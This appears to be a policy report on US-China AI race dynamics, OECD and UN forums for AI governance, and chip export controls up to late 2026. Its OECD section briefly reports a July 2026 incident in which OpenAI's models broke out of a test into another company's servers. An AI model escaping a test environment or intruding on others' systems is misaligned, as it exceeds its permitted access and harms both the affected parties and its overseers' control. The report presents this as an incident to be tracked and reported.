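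For two evenly matched rivals in a winner-takes-all race, with little doubt about what building superintelligence requires, the formulas give two thresholds for the harm from a disaster relative to the value of a safe win. If the harm is less than about 1.6 times that value, both race. Between 1.6 and 8.9 times, the game is a stag hunt, in which each prefers to pause only if the other does. Above 8.9 times, each would pause whatever the other did. More uncertainty about the technology lowers the thresholds to about 0.8 and 2.2, because racing is less likely to succeed.

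In an uneven race, the leader is more willing to pause than the laggard. Suppose the leader would win nine times out of ten when both behave alike. It then pauses, even if its rival races, once a catastrophe would be about as bad as a safe win would be good. The laggard keeps racing until a catastrophe would be about 3.7 times as bad as that. By this reasoning Washington should be more willing than Beijing to pause, which is hard to reconcile with Trump's argument that regulation could let China overtake. One explanation is that the White House thinks the lead is smaller than in this example, or the danger lower.

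Roussel and colleagues argue that fear of catastrophe is rising and that a moratorium may therefore be closer than people assume. Their evidence is weak on China. They cite open letters, polls of Americans, the 2023 summit in Britain and Biden's since-revoked executive order, none of which shows how Beijing rates the danger. Two of the authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence.

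Two papers by the economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh account for time, which the simple games leave out. Fudenberg and Koh model companies, and say the results might also apply to the United States and China. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), two developers choose their speed from moment to moment while safety research advances at a fixed, slower rate. Whenever the leading developer is ahead of safety research, both developers risk a disaster that ends all profits.

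When that risk is low, racing is the only stable pattern among strategies that depend only on each developer's position. When it is high, pacing is stable and permanent racing is not. In between, either can last, and which one does depends on expectations. In one example from this middle range, a leader that slows down against a rival that always races ends up only about 1.5% worse off than if it had raced, but that loss is enough to keep the race going. Faster safety research makes pacing easier to sustain.

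Pacing is harder when progress is hidden, because a developer that can keep a new model inside the company for a while can build a lead before its rival reacts. In the middle range, pacing then continues only if the delay is short enough.

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, find that faster detection can also do harm. In their model, stopping is permanent, and each developer suspects that the other may be the kind that never stops. Both race until disaster if they have little trust in each other, and very probably stop if they have a lot. With a moderate amount of trust, either outcome is possible, and faster monitoring can at first destroy the chance of stopping together, because each side is tempted to keep going until it has seen the other stop. Stopping first becomes worthwhile only when detection is faster still. An accord that let a country resume training if the other cheated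 would remove much of this problem, because stopping first would no longer be irreversible.

Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, likewise finds that adding cumulative risks, such as misuse and loss of control, to a model of the race could create conditions for cooperation. The models broadly support the conclusion that restraint can serve each side's own interest if the danger is great enough compared with the prize. They cannot establish whether the danger is that great, because the modelers choose the probability of disaster themselves.

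### Governments and companies

The two-state models all treat each state as one player with one set of preferences. Roussel and colleagues concede this is a simplification. An American president faces an election every four years, and may care much less about the years after leaving office than the repeated game requires. In the worked example, a president who valued next year less than a third as much as this year would break the bargain.

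Two-player models may also have too few players. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) cites a 2020 survey that counted 72 artificial general intelligence research programmes in 37 countries. Most had no chance of reaching the frontier, but several American companies do, and they race one another whatever China does. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the chance of disaster rises from zero with two teams to 60% with five when enmity is full, capability ranges up to 2 and no team knows any team's capability, including its own.

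The heads of some of these companies describe their race as a stag hunt. In January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind whether he would support a pause if every competitor paused too. He answered, "I think so." *Racing to Ruin* quotes this and Dario Amodei's reply that he would also prefer such a pause, but that an enforceable agreement was very hard to get.

Companies that fear losing ground to domestic rivals will lobby against limits, which makes an accord harder to reach. But the domestic race also works in an accord's favor, because a government can bind all its own companies at once. No company can do that to its rivals, and some executives might welcome it. China's government could do the same with Alibaba, Moonshot and its other AI companies.

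### Is China racing for the same prize?

People who argue for racing assume that China is trying to build superintelligence too. Their usual evidence is that Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, announced a roadmap to superintelligence in 2025, with more than $53 billion of investment. Roussel and colleagues report that the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank in Washington, cited this to argue that an American moratorium would give China an enormous advantage. Chinese developers have also come close enough to the frontier, with models such as Kimi K3, to make the ambition believable.

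In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, an official body that advises Congress, called for such a race by recommending a programme on the scale of the Manhattan Project to acquire artificial general intelligence. Katzke and Futerman noted a month later that this view had not yet influenced policy much, and that most of Washington wanted a general technological lead instead.

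The main evidence that China is not racing is that Chinese companies publish the weights of some of their best models. This would be strange in a winner-take-all contest, because it gives their work to every competitor. It makes more sense if the aim is customers, influence abroad and widespread use in the economy. But a trailing company might also publish weights to win users from the leaders, and it could stop once it got ahead.

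The Alibaba roadmap is good evidence about Alibaba but much weaker evidence about the Chinese state, just as OpenAI's ambitions do not show that the US government has a superintelligence programme. Official silence in Beijing would not settle the matter, since a government with a secret programme would also keep quiet. Physical evidence would be better, because Katzke and Futerman expect a superintelligence project to need data centres too big to hide. China has far less computing power than the United States. There is therefore good evidence that Chinese companies want superintelligence, but not that Beijing is racing to build it.

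How much China would give up by joining an accord depends on whether it is racing to build superintelligence. If Beijing mainly wants AI in its factories and offices, it would lose little by forgoing superintelligence, though it would still resist a limit on training compute that also restricted the models it does want. If it is racing, the same promise would be a real sacrifice, and Washington would have more reason to doubt that Beijing would keep it.

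A mistaken belief about a rival can be enough to start a race. In the higher-risk version of the worked example, a government that puts the chance of its rival's restraint below 75% will race, even if the rival never intended to race. In 1947 Albert Einstein told *Newsweek* that he would have done nothing for the atomic bomb if he had known the Germans would fail to build one. Racing can also make the mistaken belief true. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that racing makes a rival more likely to race, so if the United States raced against a Chinese programme that did not exist, it could persuade Beijing to start one.

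## The OECD and the UN as venues, 2019 to 2026

The choice of host for AI safety negotiations affects who drafts the text, who can block it and whose staff collect the evidence. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) and the United Nations (UN) have done much of the intergovernmental work on AI. The OECD has useful definitions, data and staff, but China has no vote on its Council. China and the United States both belong to the UN, but the United States has opposed the UN's recent work on AI.

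### What the OECD is

The OECD, founded in 1961 and based in Paris, collects economic data, compares government policies and writes common standards. The OECD's *Members and partners* lists 38 member countries, whose ambassadors sit on a Council that runs the organisation. Most members are rich market democracies. Under the founding convention the Council acts by mutual agreement, so a single member can block a proposal. A member can also abstain and let the others go ahead without it.

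The OECD Council acts mainly through Decisions, which legally bind every member that did not abstain, and Recommendations, which are not legally binding. Governments can also negotiate treaties at the OECD, as they did in 1997 on the bribery of foreign officials, and non-member countries can join them. The OECD could therefore host an accord of almost any legal strength, although all its AI standards so far are non-binding.

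China has been a "Key Partner" of the OECD since 2007, along with Brazil, India, Indonesia and South Africa. The rules on partners, which the OECD publishes, allow three levels of access:

- An Invitee attends one meeting at a time, and only for items that are not confidential.
- A Participant can attend all of a committee's non-confidential meetings, for a fee that was 13,800 euros a year in 2024.
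- An Associate has the same rights and obligations as a member in a particular committee or negotiation, except when members discuss admitting new countries.

Any committee can invite China as an Invitee or Participant without asking the Council. Associate status needs the Council's approval, so Washington could block it. An Associate must also commit to the committee's goals and adhere to its main legal instruments.

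China has made some use of this access. The OECD's older brochure *Active with China* counts eleven significant bodies and projects in which China took part and seven legal instruments to which it adhered. According to the OECD's *Participation Plan* for its trade committee, Brazil and Indonesia have since become candidates for full membership, but China has not.

### The 2019 principles

The OECD started working on AI policy in 2016. More than fifty experts from governments, companies, trade unions and universities met four times between September 2018 and February 2019 to prepare a text, and the Council adopted it in May 2019. The OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019) was the first standard on AI agreed between governments. It has five principles for everyone who builds or runs AI systems, covering shared benefits, human rights, transparency, safety and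 accountability, and five recommendations on national policy and international cooperation.

Countries outside the OECD can adhere to the Recommendation. According to the OECD (2024), eight had done so by December 2023, but China had not. The eight were Argentina, Brazil, Egypt, Malta, Peru, Romania, Singapore and Ukraine.

Within weeks, China accepted much of the text of the OECD's AI principles through the G20, a group of large economies to which it belongs. When G20 ministers met in Japan in June 2019, The Japan Times (2019) noted that China and Russia were taking part but had not signed the OECD principles. The ministers' statement (G20, 2019) has an annex of "G20 AI Principles" that reproduces the OECD's text almost word for word. G20 leaders welcomed these principles at their Osaka summit later that month.

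In the annex, the G20 "supports" the five principles but only "takes note of" the recommendations to governments, which in diplomatic language means acknowledging them without endorsing them. One of those recommendations is that governments work together "in the OECD and other global and regional fora". China thus endorsed the OECD's principles but not the OECD as a place to pursue them. The statement does not show which country wanted the weaker wording, and it may not have been China.

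China gave up little by endorsing the principles. The ministers described them as non-binding, and China agreed that AI developers should respect "human rights and democratic values" without changing how it understands either term. Experts drafted the standard at the OECD, and a wider group that included China then adopted it under another name. An accord could follow the same route, but China would object to receiving a finished draft if it covered training limits instead of general principles.

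The OECD has revised its text twice since then. In November 2023 the Council updated the definition of an AI system to make clear that it covers generative AI. In May 2024 it added wording on disinformation and deliberate misuse, and a provision that people should be able to override, repair or safely shut down AI systems that risk causing undue harm or behave in undesired ways. By then the principles had 47 adherents, including the European Union, according to an OECD notice (2024).

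China endorsed the G20 version of 2019, which has nothing as specific as the Recommendation's shutdown clause, the part closest to loss of control. The Recommendation's definition of an AI system is also of limited use for an accord on advanced AI, because it covers a simple recommendation system as well as a frontier model, and the Recommendation has no threshold for telling them apart. Still, the EU's AI Act uses nearly the same definition, which suggests that the OECD is good at writing language that others can use.

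### The AI partnership and the incident monitor

In July 2024 the OECD merged its AI work with the Global Partnership on AI (GPAI), a group of governments that Canada and France had launched in 2020 to support research and practical projects. The combined body kept the GPAI name, and its members include some countries outside the OECD, such as India, but not China. The OECD says the partnership's current programme includes live data on computing capacity and a policy toolkit being developed partly with non-member countries.

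The OECD's work on incidents is its most directly useful for an accord. Definitions it published in May 2024 describe an **AI incident** as an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads to actual harm to people's health, critical infrastructure, legal rights, property, communities or the environment. An **AI hazard** is an event that could plausibly lead to an incident. The OECD also runs a public monitor that gathers incidents and hazards from news reports.

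The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face would probably count as an incident under these definitions, because OpenAI's models broke into another company's servers. If the models had found a way out of the test and stopped there, the event would have been a hazard. Two months after the attack, the United States and China agreed on a direct line. A duty to report only incidents over that line would leave out near misses, which may be the more useful warnings because there is still time to act on them. The OECD's monitor cannot fill that gap because it relies on news coverage, and a near miss inside a company may never reach the press.

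Shared definitions would also make reports easier to compare. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) summarises a discussion among policy specialists that July. They discussed efforts to get more governments to use the OECD's incident categories, and the danger that different reporting methods would make comparison between jurisdictions meaningless. Beijing and Washington could use the definitions without giving the OECD any part in their talks.

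### What companies report under the Hiroshima code

In 2023 the G7, a group of seven rich democracies, agreed on a voluntary code of conduct for developers of advanced AI. The code is named after Hiroshima because Japan held the G7 presidency that year. The G7 later asked the OECD for a way to monitor whether companies were following the code. In February 2025 the OECD launched a questionnaire, which its *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework* describes as built around the code's 11 actions.

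Companies describe how they identify risks, secure their systems, share information about incidents and organise internal oversight. CADE's *OECD introduces reporting system for G7 Hiroshima AI code of conduct implementation* notes that the questions also cover safety research and ways of showing that content is authentic. The OECD publishes the answers in full. Its staff check that each company is eligible, has answered every question and has provided working links. Under the OECD's published rules, they do not check whether the answers are true. The OECD can remove a company from the list for giving false information, but someone outside the organisation would have to find the falsehood.

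The first round produced 25 reports, including those from OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon. In May 2026 the OECD (2026) launched a second version, with a simpler form for small companies and separate questions for organisations that build models and those that only use them. More than 50 organisations promised to complete it, and 35 had done so by November 19, according to the OECD's list. Ten were French, eight Japanese and seven American.

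OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft reported again. The list of reporting organizations also includes the company that runs the Paris metro and a preparatory school in South Korea. The French developer Mistral AI had promised a report but was not yet on the list. Wider participation may help ordinary businesses manage AI, but it adds little to what governments know about frontier models.

No Chinese company appears in either round. The OECD's rules admit only companies based in a country that belongs to the OECD or GPAI, or that adheres to the AI Recommendation. China meets none of these conditions, so the absence of Chinese companies does not show that they refused to take part. Infosys, an Indian company, has reported in both rounds although India is not an OECD member.

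Beijing could make Alibaba or Moonshot eligible to submit questionnaires by adhering to the Recommendation, which is expressly open to non-members. It has already endorsed the text's 2019 principles through the G20, but would have to accept the later revisions. The OECD could also change its eligibility rule, which would be even easier. Either step would let outsiders compare what Chinese and American developers say about their safety practices. But the answers would be unverified, so a government deciding whether to halt training would learn almost nothing from them.

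Support for the process among political leaders is also weak. Tanner and colleagues note that the G7 leaders' texts from the June 2026 Évian summit did not mention it, although the new version had come out only weeks before.

### Is the OECD neutral?

A host is technically neutral if its staff apply the same definitions and methods to every country and publish data that both sides can use. It is politically neutral if neither side has a built-in advantage in membership, money or votes.

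The OECD does fairly well on the technical test. Its best-known data come from PISA, which tests fifteen-year-olds in dozens of countries. Shanghai took part in 2009 and 2012 and came first both times. Critics objected that Shanghai was not typical of China. Still, Chinese authorities were willing to give the OECD data, and its staff published the results prominently even though they flattered a non-member and caused some embarrassment in the West.

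The OECD's AI data are less balanced. Its staff receive no reports from Chinese companies, though they may treat all the reports they do receive alike. The Hiroshima reports therefore cover the safety practices of American, European and Japanese companies, plus a few others, and do not represent AI safety practices worldwide.

The OECD is not politically neutral between the United States and China. The United States is a member, can block Council decisions and contributes more to the budget than any other country. China pays fees for the committees it joins. The OECD describes its Key Partner arrangement, which includes China, as a way of bringing countries "closer to OECD standards", which suggests an unequal relationship. It has also had an Informal Reflection Group on China. USCIB, an American business association, reported that its representatives were preparing to raise China's state-owned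 companies at the group's first session. Chinese officials could fairly ask whether a body where members meet to discuss China's economic model would be an impartial host.

There appears to be no prominent proposal for the OECD to host or staff talks between the two countries on frontier AI, and no well-known Chinese statement for or against the idea. Beijing has put its effort into the UN and WAICO, the organisation it founded in Shanghai in July 2026.

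The Trump administration might not want to use the OECD either, despite American influence there. Its AI Action Plan of July 2025 listed the OECD with the UN and other bodies that had proposed AI governance frameworks, and said that too many of these efforts favoured burdensome rules.

### The tax negotiations

The strongest evidence that China will negotiate at the OECD comes from corporate tax. Multinational companies can cut their tax bills by recording profits in countries with low rates. In 2013 the OECD and the G20 began a joint project to stop this, and China took part as an Associate. In 2016 they opened the project to any country willing to adopt its basic standards, and membership grew to about 140.

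In October 2021, 136 of the 140 members, including China and the United States, agreed to a deal. Its main element was a minimum tax of 15% on large multinationals. If a company paid less than that in one country, its home government could collect the difference. If the home government did not, other countries where the company operated could. A country that stayed out would therefore not protect its companies from the tax, and would leave the revenue to other countries.

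OECD staff ran a difficult negotiation in which China took part as an equal, but the conditions were favourable. The G20, where China is a full member, had backed the project from the start, Associates had the same rights as OECD members, and participation brought money to national treasuries. The same staff could probably service AI talks if Beijing and Washington both asked them to and China had equal rights from the first draft.

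The United States then backed out. On January 20, 2025, Trump ordered officials to tell the OECD that the deal had no force in the United States unless Congress acted. Republicans in Congress proposed extra taxes on investors from countries that applied the deal to American companies. In June the other G7 members agreed to exempt American-owned groups from the main rules, and Congress dropped the proposal. The wider group accepted an exemption in January 2026.

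Chinese negotiators can see that the United States helped write the tax rules, changed presidents and then obtained an exemption by threatening the countries that kept to them. Even a fair OECD secretariat could not have stopped this. The tax deal survived without full American participation because other countries could still tax companies from everywhere else. But an AI accord that exempted American companies would be close to worthless, since those companies train most of the leading models.

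### The export-credit talks

Governments help their exporters win foreign orders by offering buyers cheap loans, guarantees and insurance, known as export credits. Without common rules, governments can end up using public money to outbid one another. Since 1978 a group of mostly OECD members has followed an arrangement that limits how generous these terms can be. China did not join and became one of the world's largest lenders.

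In 2012 new talks began on rules that China and other large emerging economies would also follow. They came out of a joint US-China initiative, according to a Reuters report reproduced by ECA Watch (2020). The International Working Group on Export Credits had 18 members and met outside the OECD (European Commission, 2024). The chair rotated among the United States, China, Brazil and the EU, according to SACE's *International Working Group on Export Credits (IWG)*. In 2017 the group appointed a secretary general to keep the talks going between chairs. On paper the venue was politically neutral, and China had helped to create it.

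The talks still failed, and eleven of the members suspended the technical negotiations in November 2020, after eight years. According to the IWG vice-ministers' *Joint Statement on the Temporary Suspension of the Technical Negotiations* (2020), the main dispute was over transparency about loan terms. The members also disagreed about whether the rules should cover services as well as goods, and about standards to keep borrowers from taking on too much debt. The Star's *Western governments suspend talks on new export credit rules* (2020) lists the seven members that did not sign: China, India, Russia, South Africa, Indonesia, Israel and Malaysia.

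The statement gives only the signatories' side, and China was not alone in declining to sign. Ten of the eleven signatories already followed the OECD's arrangement and disclosed their terms to one another, so they were asking the others to accept a level of openness they were used to, while for China disclosure would have been a new concession. This explains the split better than a simple division between the West and everyone else, since Brazil signed and Israel did not.

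These talks suggest that a neutral chair is not enough when the parties disagree about what to reveal. This is a bad sign for an AI accord, because a limit on training would require China to disclose far more sensitive information than interest rates. The OECD did not host the talks, so they do not show that China refuses OECD rules because of the OECD itself. The OECD group went on without China. Its participants agreed in 2021 to stop supporting coal-fired power stations and in 2023 finished modernising their rules, which do not bind Chinese lenders.

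Under the tax deal, governments could put pressure on outsiders by taxing foreign companies' operations on their own territory. The export-credit talks offered no comparable way to make a Chinese bank publish its loans. An AI accord would need some consequence for staying out, similar to the tax, whichever organisation hosted it.

### Votes at the United Nations

Every country has one vote in the UN General Assembly, whose resolutions on AI are not binding. The United States and China are the two largest contributors to the UN's regular budget, at 22% and about 20%. These voting and funding arrangements make the UN a more politically balanced host than the OECD.

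The Biden administration proposed the UN General Assembly's first AI resolution in March 2024, and China was among its 123 co-sponsors, according to DW's *UN General Assembly adopts first AI resolution* (2024). The resolution calls for safe and trustworthy AI and wider access for poorer countries, but does not cover military uses. *The UN General Assembly Adopts U.S.-Led Resolution* (2024), an account in a law journal, stresses that the resolution creates no rules, starts no treaty negotiations and proposes no form of international governance.

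China followed in July with a resolution on helping developing countries build their own AI capacity, which the United States supported. Zhang (2024), in *UN adopts resolution on AI that China proposed*, quotes the resolution's call for an "open, fair and nondiscriminatory business environment". China regards American export controls as discriminatory, so it could later cite the phrase against them, though the wording is too general to oblige the United States to sell chips.

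| Step at the General Assembly | Result | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resolution on safe and trustworthy AI, March 2024 | No vote needed | Proposed it | Co-sponsored it |
| Resolution on building AI capacity, July 2024 | No vote needed | Supported it | Proposed it |
| Resolution creating a scientific panel and a global dialogue, August 2025 | Consensus | Did not force a vote | Supported it with the developing countries |
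| Appointment of the panel's 40 experts, February 2026 | 117 to 2, with 2 abstentions | Voted against | Voted in favour |

In August 2025, the UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which reviews existing research and issues an annual report, and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, where governments discuss policy with companies, researchers and campaigners. The United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation* records that the American delegate demanded a vote on an unrelated text the same day but let the AI resolution pass.

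The United States soon opposed this approach openly. CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals* notes that it did so at a Security Council debate in September, the day before the dialogue's launch. In February 2026 the United States insisted on a recorded vote on the panel's members. Its delegate called the panel and the dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence", according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*. Only Paraguay joined the United States in voting no. Newsday reported that America's allies in Europe and Asia voted in favour, along with China and Russia.

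Later that month Michael Kratsios, the White House technology adviser, told a summit in New Delhi, "We totally reject global governance of AI" (AFP, *US 'totally' rejects global AI governance*, 2026). The administration objects to giving any international body authority over AI, and fears that rivals would shape the standards. Nextgov's *US opposes global AI standards but sees value coordinating on ‘real-world harms’* (2026) reports a slightly softer line from the State Department that June. Coordination on actual harms is compatible with a promise to share warnings about incidents, but much harder to reconcile with a UN agency that inspects data centres.

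The panel also has difficulties with neutrality. Ukraine abstained in February because Russia had nominated an expert who, Ukraine said, had close links to state institutions and a leading state-owned bank. Britain supported the panel but asked its members to publish their rules for using evidence and handling disagreements. The panel's co-chairs, the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa, made no policy recommendations in their first report. According to Tanner and colleagues, the co-chairs thought recommendations would politicise the evidence.

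That report, presented in July 2026, covers matters relevant to a frontier accord. The length of software tasks that AI agents can complete is doubling every four to seven months, while reliable methods of controlling the agents lag behind. The United States has about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, and China has about 15%. Negotiators would have less to dispute if both governments accepted such figures, but the United States voted against the panel that produced them.

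### The Geneva dialogue

The first Global Dialogue took place in Geneva on July 6 and 7, 2026. All 193 UN members could take part, and EEAS's *The EU at the AI for Good 2026 Summit* (2026) puts attendance at more than 170 countries and over 4,200 people. The United States attended but kept its presence modest, sending Katie Strickland, a senior adviser in the White House science office, who spoke about adoption, economic growth and protecting liberty.

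A disagreement about priorities had emerged before the meeting. Six months of consultations drew more than 1,500 written submissions. Governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first. China too had urged the panel to make capacity-building a "core issue" at the General Assembly in February. Most governments have no frontier developers to regulate, so they have good reason to ask for computers and training first. A UN negotiation on frontier safety would probably have to offer them something in return, as the Montreal Protocol did with its fund.

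This agenda suits China. It can speak alongside the Group of 77, a bloc of developing countries, and offer them open-weight models and training while the United States looks isolated, and it doesn't have to limit its own frontier development. China does support the UN, but its votes there are weak evidence that it would accept a limit on AI training or foreign inspectors.

The UN could be more useful at the end of a negotiation than at the beginning. In 1996 India blocked the nuclear test ban treaty at the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva, which works by consensus. Supporters then took the text to the General Assembly, which adopted it by a large majority. If Beijing and Washington agreed on terms for AI, the Assembly could open them to other countries in the same way.

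Participants in the July discussion that Tanner and colleagues summarise came to a similar view. One compared the UN to the conductor of an orchestra, coordinating work done elsewhere. The participants doubted that the General Assembly would achieve much unless the United States and China first cooperated on something specific, such as responding to incidents involving open-weight models. So far, the dialogue has a mandate for only one more session, in New York in May 2027, while the scientific panel's members serve until February 2029.

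## Chip controls and the capability gap, 2022 to 2026

The United States already restricts the chips China needs to catch up in AI, so Chinese officials can see a proposed limit on frontier AI as part of the same policy. In September 2022, three weeks before the first broad chip controls, President Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, said in a speech that America had to keep "as large of a lead as possible" in technologies such as advanced chips. The speech gives Chinese officials reason to ask whether a proposal to slow down AI development serves the same aim.

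How much a limit would hurt China depends on the level at which it is set. A ceiling on training compute well above anything a Chinese company has used would in theory favour China, because American companies would have to stop there while Chinese companies caught up. A halt at today's models would keep the gap as it is. Export controls make both options worse for China, since Chinese companies would catch up slowly and the United States could abandon the ceiling before they reached it.

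### What China could buy at each stage

In October 2022 the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) began requiring licences, which it would normally refuse, to export to China chips that were fast both at arithmetic and at passing data to other chips. Training a large model divides the work among thousands of chips that constantly exchange results, so slow links delay all of them. The rule blocked Nvidia's A100 and its new H100, and also covered tools for making advanced chips inside China. Nvidia then sold China the A800 and later the H800, which had slower links but the same arithmetic speed.

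A year later BIS dropped the test of link speed and judged chips by their processing power, both in total and per unit of area. That ended sales of the H800. Nvidia then designed the H20, which has about 15% of the H100's peak speed but faster memory, so it is poor for training models and quite good for running them. BIS's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) extended the controls that December to more chipmaking tools and to high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits beside an AI processor, but China could still buy the H20.

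In its last days, the Biden administration issued a much broader rule, BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), which set up licensing for chips worldwide and added a control on the weights of some advanced closed models. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule.

Trump's policy on the H20 changed repeatedly. The administration required a licence for it in April 2025, promised in July to grant licences, and in August arranged to take 15% of the revenue from sales. In December Trump said that Nvidia could sell China the H200, with 25% going to the government. In January, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) introduced case-by-case review for chips of about that class. The speeds in the table are based on Nvidia's published figures for 16-bit arithmetic.

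| From | Main change | Best Nvidia AI chip China could legally buy | Peak speed (H100 = 100%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Limits on chips with both high speed and fast links | A800, then H800 | 32%, then 100% |
| October 2023 | Limits on processing power alone | H20 | 15% |
| December 2024 | More limits on memory and chipmaking tools | H20 | 15% |
| April 2025 | Licence needed for the H20 | Weaker chips such as the L20 | 12% |
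| August 2025 | Licences available for the H20 | H20, with a licence | 15% |
| January 2026 | Case-by-case review for the H200 | H200, with a licence | 100% |
| November 2026 | Limits on remote access | H200, with a licence | 100% |

The controls tightened at some points and loosened at others. In 2026, they formally allowed China to buy a better Nvidia chip than at any earlier time since the controls began, although Nvidia's newest chips remained banned.

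### Rented chips and the November 2026 rule

Chinese companies can also train models on chips they don't own by renting time on them in foreign data centres. Members of Congress had complained for years that controls on physical exports did not cover this. *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (Tang, 2026) describes Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company that sells Chinese customers computing power from data centres in Southeast Asia and is suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned a few days before the new rule appeared, after scrutiny of his ties to a former head of Megaspeed.

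BIS (2026) presented the rule as a way to stop companies using data centres in third countries to get round existing restrictions. It took effect on November 19, the day Trump met Xi in Shenzhen. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's guide, sets out the terms:

- An exporter needs a licence for advanced chips, anywhere in the world, if it knows they will go to a data centre that provides more than a set amount of computing power to companies with headquarters or a parent in China.
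- Data centres that already serve such companies above that level have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence.
- Sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil need a licence, with an exception for American-owned buyers.
- Most of the 2025 diffusion rule is formally gone, including its control on model weights.

The rule also makes it harder for some chip designers to have advanced chips made abroad. This change tightens a 2025 rule that BIS wrote to help chip factories check their customers.

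The threshold for a data centre is 12 million units of "total processing performance", the measure BIS uses to rate chips. An H100 rates about 15,800, so the limit is about 760 H100s. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s, which have the same rating. Smaller customers can therefore keep renting, but a data centre that sold a Chinese company enough computing power for a run like V3 would need a licence. How much the rule constrains Chinese companies will depend on how many licences Washington grants.

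### China's countermeasures

Beijing has restricted exports of materials that other countries need for chips and weapons. In August 2023 it began requiring licenses to export gallium and germanium, two metals used in electronics. In December 2024, a day after BIS announced its new controls, Beijing banned the sale of both metals to the United States.

Rare earths gave China much more leverage. These metals go into the magnets in motors, missiles and chipmaking machines, and China refines roughly 90% of the world's supply. In April 2025, after Trump raised tariffs, China began to license exports of seven of them. In October it added five more and claimed the right to license foreign-made goods that contained small amounts of Chinese rare earths. It would review sales for advanced chips and for AI with possible military uses case by case. Three weeks later Trump and Xi agreed on a truce. China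 suspended the October rules for a year, and Washington suspended a new rule that extended its trade blacklist to subsidiaries of listed companies. The extended truce runs out on January 10, 2027, according to Ng (2026), *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

China has also discouraged its own companies from buying chips that Washington allows. In July 2025, two weeks after Nvidia said it could sell the H20 again, China's internet regulator summoned the company over alleged security risks in the chip. In September the *Financial Times* reported that the regulator had told large firms, including ByteDance and Alibaba, to stop buying another Nvidia chip made for the Chinese market. Reuters reported in November that new state-funded data centres could use only Chinese AI chips.

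A year later Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described "a paucity of orders" for the H200, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report. He attributed this to China's effort to build its own chips. Price, licence conditions and fear of another reversal in Washington may also have deterred buyers, so the low orders do not show how strong the official pressure was.

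China is short of chips, but it has a reason to turn down H200s. Each one that a Chinese company buys is a sale that Huawei loses, and Huawei needs customers to improve its own chips and software. Turning down H200s hurts China's AI developers, who want the best chips now.

Chan (2026) reports in *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*, testimony to a House committee, that Nvidia had at least 90% of the Chinese AI chip market before 2023, but that Chinese chips made up nearly 41% of it in 2025, about half of them Huawei's. Huawei expected to make 750,000 of its new Ascend 950PR chips in 2026. By Huawei's specifications, each has about half the H100's speed at 8-bit arithmetic, so the year's output would equal about 380,000 H100s. Five American developers were already using the equivalent of 6.1 million H100s at the end of 2025.

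Chinese factories cannot buy the most advanced lithography machines, the tools that print circuits on silicon. They use older machines and print each layer in several passes, which ruins more chips and raises the cost of the rest. Bessent said Chinese chipmakers were "probably many years behind". Chan agrees that single Chinese chips will stay well behind Nvidia's for the foreseeable future. Chan adds that Huawei makes up some of the difference by wiring hundreds of its chips together, though this uses more electricity.

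### How far behind is China?

The 2026 estimates show a much smaller gap in models than in chips. Epoch AI estimates that Chinese models lagged by an average of seven months up to the end of 2025, and that open-weight models have lagged by an average of four months since then. These lags measure how long the trailing group takes to match the leaders' best score on an index that combines many tests. The four-month figure is only a proxy for the national gap, although the best open-weight models are Chinese. AISI's estimate for GLM-5.2 covers only cyber ability. In April, Chan put the gap at "several months or more".

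Users notice less of a difference. In the blind comparisons that Stanford HAI reports, the best American model led the best Chinese one by 54 points in March 2026. On the usual scale for such ratings, that means people would choose the American answer about 58% of the time. Most people ask chatbots for things that both models do well, so these votes are weak evidence of whether either could run a cyberattack.

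All of these methods could overstate or understate the gap. A developer can train a model to do well on known tests, which would make a lagging developer look closer to the leader than it is. Outsiders also usually test models only after release, and companies in both countries may have better ones they haven't released. Bloomberg Intelligence expects the two countries to move towards parity and thinks China could lead in large language models by 2030, according to InternetUA's *Дев’ять країн підписали угоду про захист технологій ШІ від Китаю* (2026). The same analysis also expects the United States to keep its lead in the most powerful base models, which is hard to reconcile with that forecast.

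The United States has several times as much computing power as China. Its lead is about seven to one based on Epoch AI's shares of the computing power added since 2022, and five to one based on the UN scientific panel's figures, which cover only the 500 largest AI supercomputers. Epoch AI's count by owner puts China even lower, partly because it attributes a chip that a Chinese developer rents in Malaysia to the chip's owner. That count therefore understates the computing power Chinese developers can use.

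Better methods partly explain how China can be only months behind with a fifth or a seventh of the computing power. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), a paper by researchers including several from Epoch AI, estimates that the compute needed to reach a given level of ability halves about every eight months. At that rate, a developer with a fifth of a rival's compute would reach the same level about 19 months later, and one with a seventh about 22 months later. Both figures are more than twice China's actual lag.

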